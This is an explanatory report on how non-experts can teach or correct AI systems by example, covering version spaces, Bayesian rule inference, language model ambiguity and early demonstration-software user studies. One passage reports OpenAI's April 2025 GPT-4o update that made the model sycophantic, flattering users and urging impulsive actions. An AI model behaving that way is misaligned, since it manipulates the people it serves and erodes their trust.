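# Letting non-experts specify and correct AI behavior through examples

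## What does it mean to specify or correct an AI by example?

Specifying an AI by example means showing the system what to do in particular cases and leaving it to infer the general rule. The alternative is to write out the rule, in a programming language or in plain words. To correct an existing system by example, a person supplies a new case, labels an answer good or bad, or rewrites an output, and the system changes its behavior to fit. Many people who want to do this are non-experts, meaning they know the task but have no training in programming or machine learning.

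Myers gives a small example in *Demonstrational Interfaces*, a chapter of a 1993 book on teaching software by demonstration. A user wants to delete every file ending in ".ps" from a folder and drags one such file to the trash, then another. Software that monitors for repetition could detect the pattern and offer to delete the rest, without the user having written any code or stated a rule.

Myers favored this style of interface, arguing that most computer users cannot program and that people make fewer mistakes when working through a concrete case than when reasoning in the abstract. He also noted drawbacks. Software that infers a rule can go wrong even when the user has made no mistake, whereas software that only replays recorded actions goes wrong only if the user does, bugs aside. Some things also take longer to demonstrate than to name. A user can pick "toggle" from a menu with one click,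 but demonstrating it means switching from on to off and from off to on, because either demonstration alone could also mean "always turn off" or "always turn on".

Ben Shneiderman, another interface researcher, objected in 1991 that complex inference takes control and predictability away from the user. Myers replied that modern software is too complicated for anyone to specify completely, so the computer has to fill the gaps. He added that good feedback can restore the user's control. User studies can test whether it does so in practice.

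### Demonstrations and examples

Researchers use the names "programming by demonstration" and "programming by example" for this kind of teaching, but not consistently. In a 1993 glossary, Myers, Smith and colleagues treated the names as synonyms, although they distinguished systems that follow the trace of a user's actions from systems that use only inputs and outputs. That distinction is worth keeping, so this report uses the two names to mark it. Programming by demonstration means creating a program by performing the task while the computer records and generalizes the actions. Programming by example means creating a program by giving sample inputs and the outputs wanted for them.

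Flash Fill, a feature that Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, uses programming by example. Le, Raza and colleagues illustrate it with telephone numbers in *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017). The user types "(323) 708-7700" beside the cell "323-708-7700", and "(555) 988.0139" beside "555.988.0139". Without any record of how the user arrived at these answers, Flash Fill searches for a small program that turns each input into its output, then runs that program on the remaining rows.

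Demonstration has recently returned as a commercial product. OpenAI released Record & Replay on June 18, 2026, as Vaughan reported in *Record and Replay* (2026). A Mac user performs a workflow, such as filing an expense claim, while OpenAI's agent Codex observes the actions and the contents of the windows. Codex then drafts a "skill", which is written instructions covering when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. Anthropic began offering a similar recorder for its Claude assistant a month later, according to Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026).

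A recording shows what the user did but not why, so even the current OpenAI and Anthropic products for teaching by demonstration rely on users to explain themselves in words. In *Record & Replay*, OpenAI advises users to state, before recording, the goal and the inputs that will vary, and to add "hidden preferences" such as naming conventions or decision points afterwards. In *How to create custom skills*, Anthropic tells users to talk while they work, to explain what the screen alone does not show, such as why they skip a step or how they choose between two options.

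### A librarian and two edited replies

In a hypothetical case, a library runs an AI assistant that answers patrons' questions. One patron asks how much ibuprofen an adult may take for a headache, another asks how often a child with a fever may have it, and the assistant gives a dose both times. A librarian reviewing the conversations deletes everything about the drug from both replies and leaves only the assistant's offer to help find a book. She means "give no dosing advice", but her edits don't include that reason.

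The two edits fit that rule. They fit "never discuss health" equally well, and "never mention ibuprofen" too. The three rules come apart only on questions she has not yet seen:

| Patron's question | "Give no dosing advice" (what she means) | "Never discuss health" | "Never mention ibuprofen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much paracetamol may I take? | Withholds the dose | Refuses | Gives the dose |
| Where are the books on diabetes? | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
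| Who discovered ibuprofen? | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |

Each of the three is a candidate rule, meaning a rule that agrees with all the examples given so far. The set of all candidate rules that a system can express is its version space. A new example shrinks the version space by eliminating the rules that disagree with it. If the librarian had also approved a reply about diabetes books, that example would have eliminated "never discuss health". While several rules remain, the examples don't determine which one is right, so what the assistant does next depends on its prior, which is its built-in preference among candidate rules. Myers, Smith and colleagues called this preference "bias" and regarded it as indispensable, because without one a learner has no useful way to choose among the many generalizations that fit the same examples.

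These terms come from systems that search through explicit rules. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no list of such rules, so "the rule it learned" is shorthand for the pattern its replies turn out to follow. The shorthand is still useful because the librarian faces the same difficulty with both kinds of system.

Her edits are a correction, which is a change meant to alter an existing system's behavior through a new example, a label, an edited output or an edited instruction. The scope of a correction is the set of cases it is meant to change, here every question that the assistant would otherwise answer with a dose. A side effect is a change in behavior outside that scope. For example, the assistant might stop helping people find books on diabetes. This would come from overgeneralization, which means applying a lesson to cases its teacher did not mean it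 to cover. The narrow rule misses most of the scope because it still allows paracetamol doses, and it also has the side effect of blocking a harmless question about the history of ibuprofen.

### Ways to shape a language model

A language model's replies depend on the text it reads before answering and on its weights, the internal numbers set by training. Her edits could correct the assistant by changing either. Ordinary users of commercial chatbots can change some of the text and submit ratings that may later affect the weights, but changing the weights deliberately is a job for developers.

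The simplest method is to put examples in the prompt, the text that a user sends to the model. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the examples affect only the conversation that contains them. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, examples are among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, provided that they vary enough to keep the model from picking up "unintended patterns". Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* recommends starting with one example and adding more only if the output still isn't right. These recommendations are in tension, since a single example can't provide variety. One example may well be enough to convey a summary style, but the librarian's two are clearly not enough because both are about ibuprofen.

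Editing instructions also changes only text, but the text persists. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply across conversations, and OpenAI notes that changes to them affect only future conversations. The system prompt sits above these and contains instructions that whoever deploys the assistant places ahead of every conversation. In the library's case, a vendor or an IT department probably controls it, and the librarian could change it only with their permission. Skills are instructions too. Anthropic lets users on all its plans write them by hand, but recording one requires a Mac and a Pro, Max or Team subscription. Claude determines when to use a skill from its description, which can be at most 200 characters. The description in effect sets the skill's scope, so a user who words it loosely can expect Claude to use the skill where it does not belong.

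An edited answer can be stored in memory or used for training. Memory is a store of remembered details that the model can draw on in later chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user can type a correction into the memory summary, delete a saved memory, or select "Don't mention this again", which makes future references less frequent but doesn't remove the original source. The summary may omit details, and the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. In training, a developer can collect corrected replies and train the model to produce answers like them, which changes the weights for everyone who uses that model. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on, but OpenAI decides how to use them.

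Ratings give the user even less say. A thumbs-down marks an answer as bad without indicating which part was bad or what would have been better. The company that receives the rating may use it in training, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company also stores the entire conversation for up to five years when a user rates an answer. Any user can rate answers, but the developer decides how much the ratings count.

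Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. In the supervised form that Google Cloud offers developers, the examples are labeled, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the gap between the model's predictions and those labels. A developer working for the library could fine-tune its assistant on a few dozen edited replies, and the assistant would then apply what it learned from them without a reminder in the prompt. Thinking Machines Lab opened a fine-tuning service called Tinker to general use in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025), while OpenAI is closing its own self-serve service. OpenAI has turned away organizations new to fine-tuning since May 7, 2026, and its existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

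Researchers can edit a model's weights directly, without further training. They compute a change to selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular prompt, such as an updated fact. This requires access to the weights, which the makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not give their users. Developers can edit openly published models this way, but doing so takes technical skill that non-experts by definition lack.

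### Specifying, correcting and predicting

Teaching an AI by example involves three tasks that discussions often conflate, though they call for different evidence. Specifying new behavior means getting a system to do something it did not do before. Correcting existing behavior means changing part of what it does without changing the rest. The third task, predicting what else will change, falls to the person alone, who can get it wrong even when the correction succeeds.

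Anthropic's skill recorder separates the first two situations on screen. When a recording covers new ground, Claude proposes a new skill. When it overlaps a skill the user already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill. The user can read the proposal before accepting it. The second situation is more delicate because a change can damage behavior that already works. A person who teaches an assistant to write a weekly report can judge the result by reading the report. The librarian's assistant already answers hundreds of kinds of question acceptably, so her correction is good only if it stops the doses and leaves nearly all the other answers alone. Her two edits don't show which answers should stay the same.

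Prediction is harder to check. A Flash Fill user with a short column can look down it, spot a wrong entry and supply another example. Le and colleagues note that this becomes cumbersome or impossible in a large spreadsheet, and they quote a warning from John Walkenbach, a writer of Excel textbooks, that many users will glance at a few filled cells and assume the rest are right. Reading the inferred program did not solve the problem even for people who could program, because the programs were hard to read and users were unsure what they wanted in cases they had not yet met. Checking is harder still for the librarian, because patrons have not yet written most of her rows.

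One response is interactive machine learning, in which a user repeatedly gives a learning system feedback and sees the result. The librarian would make her edits, try a few new questions and edit again. But she would catch only the errors she thinks to look for, so she still needs some idea of where side effects are likely to appear.

Professionals with far more information have got this wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, with training that included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model markedly sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and several other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.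 The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. Within days it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, then returned users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The people who pressed those buttons were each judging one answer. They could not see what their ratings would add up to, and OpenAI's own staff did not see it in time. Proposals to give ordinary people a part in overseeing AI would make librarians, nurses and teachers overseers, meaning people with the authority to judge and change how an AI behaves. They already have buttons and edit boxes, but to correct an AI responsibly they need a method whose effects they understand, at least well enough to know that stopping the advice on ibuprofen will not also block information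 on diabetes.

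## Why do a few examples leave the intended rule open?

The librarian's two edits fit three candidate rules, and more edits of the same kind would not have ruled any of them out. The number of rules that still fit depends on which rules the system can express and which cases the teacher supplies.

### Eliminating rules one example at a time

Suppose someone wants to teach a computer what "sorted in ascending order" means. The person labels the lists [1,3,6,9,14,18], [1,2,3,4,5] and [0,1] "sorted" and the list [3,1,12,2,7] "not sorted". A volunteer with no background in computer science wrote these four examples for an experiment that Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*

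A learner that works by elimination tests every rule it can express against the first example, keeps the rules that agree with the label, and tests those on the next example. The table tracks five possible rules across the volunteer's lists and one more example, [1,5,2], labeled "not sorted".

| Rule for "sorted" | Three "sorted" lists | [3,1,12,2,7], "not sorted" | [1,5,2], "not sorted" |
|---|---|---|---|
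| No element is smaller than the one before it (intended) | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The first element is below 2 | Fits | Fits | Eliminated |
| The second element is at least the first | Fits | Fits | Eliminated |
| The last element is the largest | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The last element is at least the first | Fits | Eliminated | |

Two poor rules, "the first element is below 2" and "the second element is at least the first", fit all of the volunteer's examples. The unsorted list [1,5,2] rules out both. It starts with 1 and its second element is larger, so both rules would class it as sorted. The list [9,8,7] would have ruled out neither, because both rules correctly class it as unsorted. The rule "the last element is the largest" still fits after [1,5,2] is added. Ruling it out takes a list such as [2,1,5], which is unsorted but ends with its largest number.

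"The list does not contain 12" also fits the volunteer's four examples, but a system with no way to express that rule will never consider it. Designers use such limits to narrow the search. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) describes the language in which Flash Fill writes its programs, which covers common text patterns, cutting and joining text, and restricted loops. This confines the search to programs its engineers thought promising, but the language may not be able to express the rule a user has in mind.

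Among the rules that fit the examples, many systems prefer the one that takes the least to express. For the volunteer's lists, this preference favors the wrong rule. Checking that a list is sorted means comparing every neighboring pair, however long the list, whereas checking that "the first element is below 2" means looking at one number. A system in the experiment did learn the rule about 2. The same preference can help when the examples are different. Hocquette and colleagues describe a participant who tried to teach "return the last element" with two lists of four elements, but a system learned the simpler "return the fourth element". A single list of six elements was enough to teach "last", because "return the sixth element" takes more to express than "return the last element".

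### How one mistake can empty the version space

Checking the rules one by one works for a table of five, but in a real editing task the number of candidate rules multiplies with every step. SMARTedit, a text editor that learned repetitive edits from demonstrations, handled this with version space algebra, a method that Tessa Lau, Steven Wolfman, Pedro Domingos and Daniel Weld published in 2003. The editor kept a small version space for each simple part of an edit and combined these spaces without listing every program.

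A user tidying a list of contacts moves the cursor from the start of the line "Tel: 555-0182" to just before the first digit. The move could mean "go five characters to the right" or "go to just after the next occurrence of" some piece of text. Five pieces of text would fit, starting with the space alone, then the colon and space, and so on up to the whole of "Tel: ". A union operation combines the character counts and the text searches into one space of possible cursor moves. The user then repeats the move on "Mobile: 555-0147". This rules out the character count and the three longer search texts, which need an "l" right before the colon. The space alone and the colon with its space still fit, but they would give different results on "Home tel: 555-0199", where the first space comes after "Home".

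The algebra saves storage in two ways. For text searches, the system needs to store only the shortest and longest texts that work, because every text between them also works. For edits with several steps, a join operation links the spaces of candidate rules for each step. If each of five steps has six candidate rules, there are 6^5, or 7,776, possible programs, but the system stores only 30 rules as long as each step can be checked separately.

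The method is fragile, however. If the user clicks one character too far on a third line and leaves the cursor after the first digit, neither remaining rule puts the cursor there, so elimination removes both and the version space is empty. SMARTedit then made no predictions, and the user had to start over, according to *Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008), a paper on the usability problems that kept programming by demonstration from catching on. The same thing happened to users who made no mistake but wanted something the system could not express.

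One slip can do this much damage because a single inconsistent example permanently eliminates a rule, however many correct demonstrations support it. An empty version space at least makes the failure visible, but the user cannot tell from it whether the cause was a stray click or a rule missing from the system's options.

A less strict learner lowers a rule's probability when an example contradicts it but does not eliminate the rule. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses such a learner in an arithmetic task with 17 possible answers. Under the learner's model, each example has a 95% chance of showing the right answer, and the other 16 answers share the remaining 5% equally. An example that fits only a wrong rule therefore lowers the right rule's odds against that rule by a factor of 304 (0.95 divided by 0.05/16), and one good example that fits only the right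 rule restores them.

### When the examples favor one surviving rule

Elimination leaves the ranking of the survivors entirely to the prior. In Bayesian inference, the standard mathematics for updating probabilities on evidence, the examples help to rank them too. A rule's posterior, meaning its probability after the examples, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting those examples if the rule were true. If the examples are random draws from the cases that satisfy the rule, each particular case comes up with probability 1/size, where "size" is the number of cases that satisfy it. For a rule that fits all n examples, this gives

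posterior ∝ prior × (1 / size)^n

and for a rule that any example contradicts, the posterior is zero. Smaller rules gain on larger ones with every example they both fit, which psychologists call the size principle.

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, used a number game in 1999 to study how people infer a rule from a few examples. Players see some numbers from 1 to 100 that fit a hidden rule and judge which others belong. Suppose they see 16, 8, 2 and 64. These are all among the 50 even numbers in the range, but they are also among the six powers of two from 2 to 64. If the rule were "even numbers", drawing four powers of two would be very unlikely. Before considering how plausible each rule was to begin with, the four examples favor "powers of two" by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. After 16 alone, the ratio would have been only about 8 to 1.

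The size principle alone, though, would favor an even smaller set, the one containing just 2, 8, 16 and 64. The examples are (6/4)^4, or about 5, times as likely under that set as under the six powers of two. Only a low prior on that set keeps a player from concluding that the hidden rule covers exactly the numbers already shown.

The Bayesian player calculates the chance that a new number belongs by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that include it. For example, a player might consider only "even numbers" and "powers of two" and think them equally likely at the start. After seeing 16, this player gives 10 an 11% chance of belonging. After seeing all four numbers, the player gives it about a 0.02% chance.

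This reasoning assumes that the examples are random draws from the rule, but the librarian edited replies that she happened to come across. If questions about doses outnumber questions that mention ibuprofen by ten to one, the formula favors "never mention ibuprofen" over "give no dosing advice" by 10^2, or 100 to 1, because two dosing questions in a row would rarely both concern the same drug. However, her reason for editing had no influence on which questions patrons had asked, so the two cases were equally likely to turn up under either rule. Size therefore drops out of the formula, leaving only elimination and the prior. A system built on the random-draw assumption will assign too much probability to the narrow rule because both questions happened to concern ibuprofen.

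When a teacher picks examples on purpose, the learner can also consider what the teacher would have shown under each rule. In the earlier example, a player sees 16 and must choose between "even numbers" and "powers of two." A helpful teacher who meant "even numbers" would have avoided 16, since 10 or 38 would have ruled out powers of two immediately. If the teacher picks each number in proportion to how strongly it would point a simple Bayesian learner to the intended rule, the odds in favor of powers of two rise from about 8 to 1 to about 69 to 1. Hocquette and colleagues summarize a 2014 study by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths in which human teachers also chose examples deliberately. They preferred examples showing the middle and the extent of a category, and this helped people learn.

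Deliberate teaching is efficient when the learner knows it is happening. A learner that wrongly assumes it is being taught this way reads meaning into omissions. If a system mistook the librarian for a careful teacher, it would treat the absence of paracetamol from her edits as a sign that paracetamol doses are fine, when she may not have reached that conversation yet.

### Do language models bring human-like background knowledge?

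Most of these rival rules look silly to people, who wouldn't take "sorted" to mean "starts below 2". Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may have the background knowledge that lets people dismiss such rules. If so, a few examples would be enough.

Li and Ellis describe a case in which the examples turn "NY" into "New York" and "CA" into "California". Their model wrote a program containing a table of American states, including states that never appeared in the examples. A search limited to text-cutting operations could not have produced that table.

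Li and Ellis reported mixed results in 2024. Language models without task-specific training did poorly at programming by example, so they fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder, an open model for writing code, on synthetic problems generated from a few dozen seed problems. Their system generated many programs, discarded those that contradicted the examples and picked at random among the rest. On a hard set of text-editing problems, the larger version got every held-out test case right for 82% of the problems, compared with 33% for Flash Fill. But performance depended on training with similar problems. A smaller version scored 76% when its seeds came from the same collection as the test problems, and 59% when they came from a simpler one. Coding models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are out of date. Still, the drop shows that this model's prior reflected the problems its developers had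 trained it on, which may not resemble what a particular user wants.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people's priors directly with a language model's by giving the model the number game. They took 255 sets of one to four example numbers from an existing collection of human judgments. For each set, they asked OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged, and averaged its answers over ten trials. After a single example, people extended their guesses to nearby numbers and to numbers that fit the same rule, such as other multiples of five. The model accepted little besides the example. With four examples, its answers came about as close to a Bayesian model's predictions as people's did.

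To find out why, Bazigaran and Sohn removed parts of the Bayesian model and measured how well each version matched the answers. The scores below are divergences, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Balance between rules and number ranges fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
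| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable rule | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores the prior and maximizes fit to the examples | 0.66 | 0.42 |

People answer as if they keep several rules in mind and average over them. A model that does this matches their answers much better than one that commits to a single rule. o1-mini's answers look more like those of a learner with no useful prior. For such a learner, the best explanation of the number 16 is the set that contains only 16, which would explain why o1-mini tends not to generalize from a single example. In the library example, this kind of learner would stop giving ibuprofen doses but keep giving paracetamol doses.

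The comparison is limited because much stronger models have replaced o1-mini, and Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests of newer ones. The Bayesian model used as the benchmark is also imperfect. Dropping the size principle hardly changed how well it matched people's judgments, so the (1/size)^n term may matter less to human judgment than the textbook account implies. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a neural network that first learned to imitate Tenenbaum's model and then trained on the same collection of human judgments. The network predicted those judgments considerably better than Tenenbaum's model did, which means that people's judgments depend on something his list of rules and ranges leaves out.

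Strong background knowledge can also lead a learner away from what the examples show. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (2025), Han and McClelland taught people and three open language models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. The learners studied only neighboring pairs, then judged all the others. Some rankings put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and others did the opposite. Fine-tuned models got 78.5% of the test questions right when the ranking matched expectations and 72.8% when it didn't. People scored 90.4% and 85.8%, respectively.

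Han and McClelland conclude that prior expectations influence the models more than they influence people, because only the models' gap was statistically reliable. This is weak support for the comparison because the gaps were similar, at 5.8 and 4.6 points, and a gap of that size could easily miss significance with 54 people in the analysis. The models' gap is reliable enough, and it matters for corrections because libraries, clinics and schools often need an assistant to follow a local rule that goes against the usual expectation.

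The rule a model prefers may also depend on details that a teacher would consider irrelevant. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) tested models that accept both images and text, using examples in which either color or shape could be the rule. The models' preference between color and shape depended on whether they saw the objects or read descriptions of them, and on the order in which a description mentioned the features. A teacher who assumes that a model generalizes as people do would be unlikely to expect it to learn different rules from "a red square" and "a square that is red".

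### What models do with ambiguous examples

When a prompt's examples fit more than one rule, GPT models systematically favor some rules over others, according to earlier experiments cited in the literature review of *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). For instance, they tend to classify a text by its sentiment rather than by particular words in it, even when both fit the labels equally well.

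Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) clearly demonstrate the problem in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They showed a small open model two examples, in which the answer for [2,5] was 2 and the answer for [3,4] was 4. The intended rule was "choose the even number", and the model followed it on new lists 94% of the time. They then changed [3,4] to [4,3], keeping 4 as the answer. Now "choose the first number" fitted both examples as well as the intended rule did, and the model's score on the same new lists fell to 0%.

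Yang and colleagues count this as a failure because they wanted the even number. But the ambiguous examples gave the model no reason to prefer it, and another user might have written the same two examples to teach "choose the first number". The experiment instead shows that when examples fit two rules equally well, a model's prior can lead it to follow one of them in the large majority of its answers.

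More examples help only if they rule out competing rules. Tong and colleagues compared two pools of examples for the same tasks, one that several plausible rules could explain and one that narrowed down the rule better. In the sports task, the examples paired countries with sports, and the model had to name the sport for a new country. As the number of examples rose from two to eight, a large Qwen model's accuracy rose from 42% to 60% with clearer examples, but went from 27% to 20% with ambiguous ones, a drop small enough to be noise. Adding clear examples did not always help. In a second task, which paired companies with people, the large model's accuracy fell from 94% to 85% as clear examples were added, while a smaller model's rose from 91% to 99%. Clear examples still led to higher accuracy than ambiguous ones in every comparison.

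Their arithmetic experiment shows that examples leave the intended rule open when other possible rules fit them too. The possible rules were addition, subtraction and multiplication, with answers that wrap around after 16 as the hours on a clock do after 12. The input (0,0) gives 0 under all three rules, so even a thousand such examples wouldn't help the learner choose between them. An input for which the three rules give different answers multiplies the odds in favor of addition, the true rule, by about 224 on average. Small networks trained on 64 examples had an error of 0.3% when every example separated the rules and 4.8% when only a quarter did. Like (0,0), the librarian's two ibuprofen edits don't distinguish between the possible rules.

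Adding examples one at a time can also shift a model's interpretation unpredictably. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a newly trained model, describes a clumsily worded Russian question meant to ask how long crows incubate their eggs. With no examples in the prompt, the model gave the number of eggs. With one example it gave the breeding season, and with two it gave the incubation time. A user who stopped after one example would have concluded that examples do not work. This is a single anecdote, however, about a model without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

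### Better guesses can still hide the alternatives

Better guesses about the intended rule don't necessarily remove the ambiguity. Defenders of language models can reasonably argue that most of these experiments used small or outdated models, and that the leading models of late 2026 probably guess better. A model with a better prior does guess right more often, which helps, especially when users' wishes are typical.

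Suppose 100 librarians make the same two ibuprofen edits, but 90 of them mean "give no dosing advice" and ten mean "never discuss health". The assistant cannot tell the two groups apart from their edits. If it always adopts the dosing rule, it will be right for 90 librarians and wrong for the other ten, and even a more capable model could not do better with the same information. Those ten are unlikely to notice the mistake, because they would probably test the assistant by asking about ibuprofen again, and both rules give the result they want on that question.

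So whether users can tell that the system guessed is a separate measure from how often it guesses right. SMARTedit's empty version space was frustrating, but it showed users that something had gone wrong. A language model, by contrast, nearly always produces an answer, and a lucky guess reads much like a well-supported answer.

The model may still contain signs of the ambiguity. Yang and colleagues found that some attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one place in the text to another, produce output that amounts to a description of the task, such as "city" or "opposite". In one test, the model had to name the maker of each product, but one example paired a North Korean missile with "North Korea", which could be its maker or its country. Compared with clear examples, the ambiguous ones activated the heads for "maker" less and the heads for "country" more.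 Researchers could measure this competition between the two readings, but a librarian using the model would see only its answer and could not inspect the heads. These results are exploratory and come from simple tasks.

A model's own probabilities may not reliably show when examples fit more than one rule, though in principle the model should divide its probability between the possible readings. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports, from theory and from experiments on artificial and real text, that the more evenly the next word could go several ways, the harder it is for a model to learn the right probabilities. If the same is true of rules, a model's confidence will be least trustworthy when the examples fit several rules about equally well, which is when a user most needs it.

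Users can also ask the model what else the examples might mean. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how completely models can answer that kind of request, using puzzles for which a computer can list every valid explanation. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, leading models of 2025, found at least 95% of the explanations in puzzles about cause and effect and about stacked blocks when there were fairly few to find. When the cause-and-effect puzzles had 160 valid explanations and the block puzzles had 125, all three models still proposed nothing invalid, but they found only 58% to 79% of the explanations, and the rest of their answers were repeats. In a third kind of puzzle, about logical formulas, models strongly favored simple explanations, and none of the seven tested found any of the more complex ones without special prompting.

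This is fairly encouraging for the librarian. She doesn't need 160 alternatives, and a current model could very likely name "never discuss health" and "never mention ibuprofen" if she asked. But she has to think of asking, and she has no reason to when the assistant has just done what she wanted on both test questions.

A system that returns only one program can hide the fact that others fit the examples equally well. Li and Ellis's fine-tuned system generated at least one fully correct program for 88% of the text-editing problems, but the program it chose was correct for only 82%. In the 6% that make up the difference, a correct and an incorrect program both fitted the examples, and the system chose between them at random and got the wrong one. It could have run both programs on the rest of the user's data and asked the user about the rows where their outputs differed.

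An earlier design by one of the same researchers keeps track of such alternatives. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), a language model proposes rules for the number game in plain words, and a separate Bayesian calculation weighs them against the examples. Because the weights are explicit, a system built this way could report that two rules are about equally likely. A chatbot that answers using only one of those rules doesn't tell the user about the other.

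## What happened when non-programmers taught software by demonstration?

Users are more likely to catch a wrong guess if they see it before the system acts on it. *Eager* (Cypher, 1991) describes a program built on this idea at Apple and tested on seven people. Other researchers have observed people teaching drawing programs, text editors and web tools. Most of these studies were small, with seven to 27 participants, and several included people who could program. They are still useful because they record what users did when the system guessed wrong, which accuracy scores on test problems don't show.

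### Handing over a task

Eager ran in the background of HyperCard, an Apple program for storing information on linked cards. Suppose a user is listing the subjects of a stack of messages. She copies the first subject, goes to her list, types "1." and pastes, then does the same for the second message with "2." Eager compared each new action with earlier ones. When it found two similar actions, such as copying the top line of one card and then of the next, it treated the second as the start of a new round. If it found a pattern linking every action in the two rounds, it displayed an icon and highlighted in green the item it predicted the user would choose next. If the user chose something else, Eager revised its program. When the user clicked the icon, Eager finished the task.

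Cypher gave each of the seven people three repetitive tasks and told them nothing about Eager. They did the tasks correctly in 17 of the 21 attempts, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17, even though people used different strategies and some changed their approach from one round to the next. Three people clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, three did several more steps by hand first, and one never clicked it.

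The 17 successes show that Eager could find a pattern, but not how often its finished work matched what the user wanted. Cypher left that question to a planned field study. The three people who clicked at once had not followed the green highlights, which showed Eager's guess in advance and could help only those who waited to look. He therefore also wanted to know whether some people would keep using Eager without checking it.

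All seven users were uncomfortable giving up control when Eager took over, even though its feedback was unusually direct and Myers argued that good feedback can restore the user's control. In response, Cypher made Eager save a copy of any stack of cards before modifying it and added a stepping mode that pauses for confirmation before each action. He had not yet tested either change with users. A saved copy helps only if the user notices the damage, and confirming every action uses up some of the time that automation saves.

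The highlights also couldn't show where a repetition would end. Cypher imagined a user who expects a system to delete the documents in one folder and then watches it delete every document on the disk. Each highlighted step would have looked right until the program left the folder. Eager limited this risk by stopping at the end of the smallest structure it was working through, such as one stack of cards.

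In *Automating iterative tasks with programming by demonstration*, Paynter (2000) tested Familiar, a system that learned repetitive tasks in ordinary Macintosh programs. None of his ten volunteers reported feeling that they had lost control. They were students or recent graduates, and four had little computer experience. Paynter's explanation is that they had already done the tasks without Familiar, could choose whether to use it, and found the tasks tedious enough to welcome help. This is plausible, but he did not run a version of the study without these conditions.

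With little training, all ten of Paynter's volunteers used Familiar to automate repetitive work. But when they could also use multiple selection, which applies one command to many selected items, they mostly preferred it. One task was to convert 63 image files, which took about 15 actions per file. Nine people either did this task with both tools available or explained how they would do it. All nine chose Familiar to save the files in a new format, because multiple selection couldn't do that. Apart from this step and the ones next to it, they chose multiple selection for 19 subtasks and Familiar for one. Multiple selection was fast and they already knew it. It also stopped at the end of the selected files, whereas users had to tell Familiar how many times to repeat.

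### Explaining what a demonstration means

Eager and Familiar only had to continue a pattern. Users had more trouble when a system needed the reason for an action. Maulsby and Witten's *An Instructible Agent for Programming by Demonstration* describes Metamouse, a system from around 1990 that learned editing tasks in a simple drawing program. Metamouse, which appeared on screen as a turtle named Basil, learned from contact between shapes. If a user dragged a box until it met a line, Metamouse recorded the contact and tried to reproduce it with the next box.

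Metamouse did not register heights or gaps, so users had to represent them as contacts between objects. To teach even spacing, they had to draw an extra line or box as wide as the gap and place each new box against it. To sort boxes by height, they could drag a horizontal line up from below, so that it reached the top of the shortest box first. Metamouse marked the contacts it treated as important with black tacks and those it treated as incidental with white tacks. Users could click a tack to change its color.

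Seven people tried it: a graphic designer, three programmers and three geologists. They read a one-page manual that explained the turtle's limits, then worked through drawing tasks such as spacing a row of boxes evenly. Maulsby and Witten ended the trials early because the problems were already clear. After one failure, all but one participant consistently saw that they would need to draw aids. Participants found it easy to align boxes against a line, but sorting by height puzzled everyone because they thought they had to express height in terms of touch and believed this was impossible.

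A less obvious restriction caused more confusion. Metamouse could learn to repeat an action across a set of objects only if it had not encountered those objects earlier in the task. One user followed the manual's advice to draw an aid, but the wedge-shaped aid crossed most of the boxes when it was first drawn, so Metamouse counted them as already encountered and never started to repeat. Maulsby and Witten found that any failure to form a loop "utterly confused" people. As with SMARTedit's empty version space, users could see the failure but not its cause. Few users complained about wrong predictions, and most complaints were about getting no prediction.

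Several of them said they would rather explain properties and relations in words. *The Turvy Experience* reports Maulsby's follow-up study, in which a researcher hidden behind a screen played Turvy, a teachable computer agent that listened as well as watched. The researcher followed rules that limited what Turvy could infer and which words it could recognize, and the participants knew that Turvy was a simulation. After a pilot with four people, Maulsby ran the main experiment with eight: three secretaries, four computer scientists and a psychology student. They taught Turvy to reformat a bibliography.

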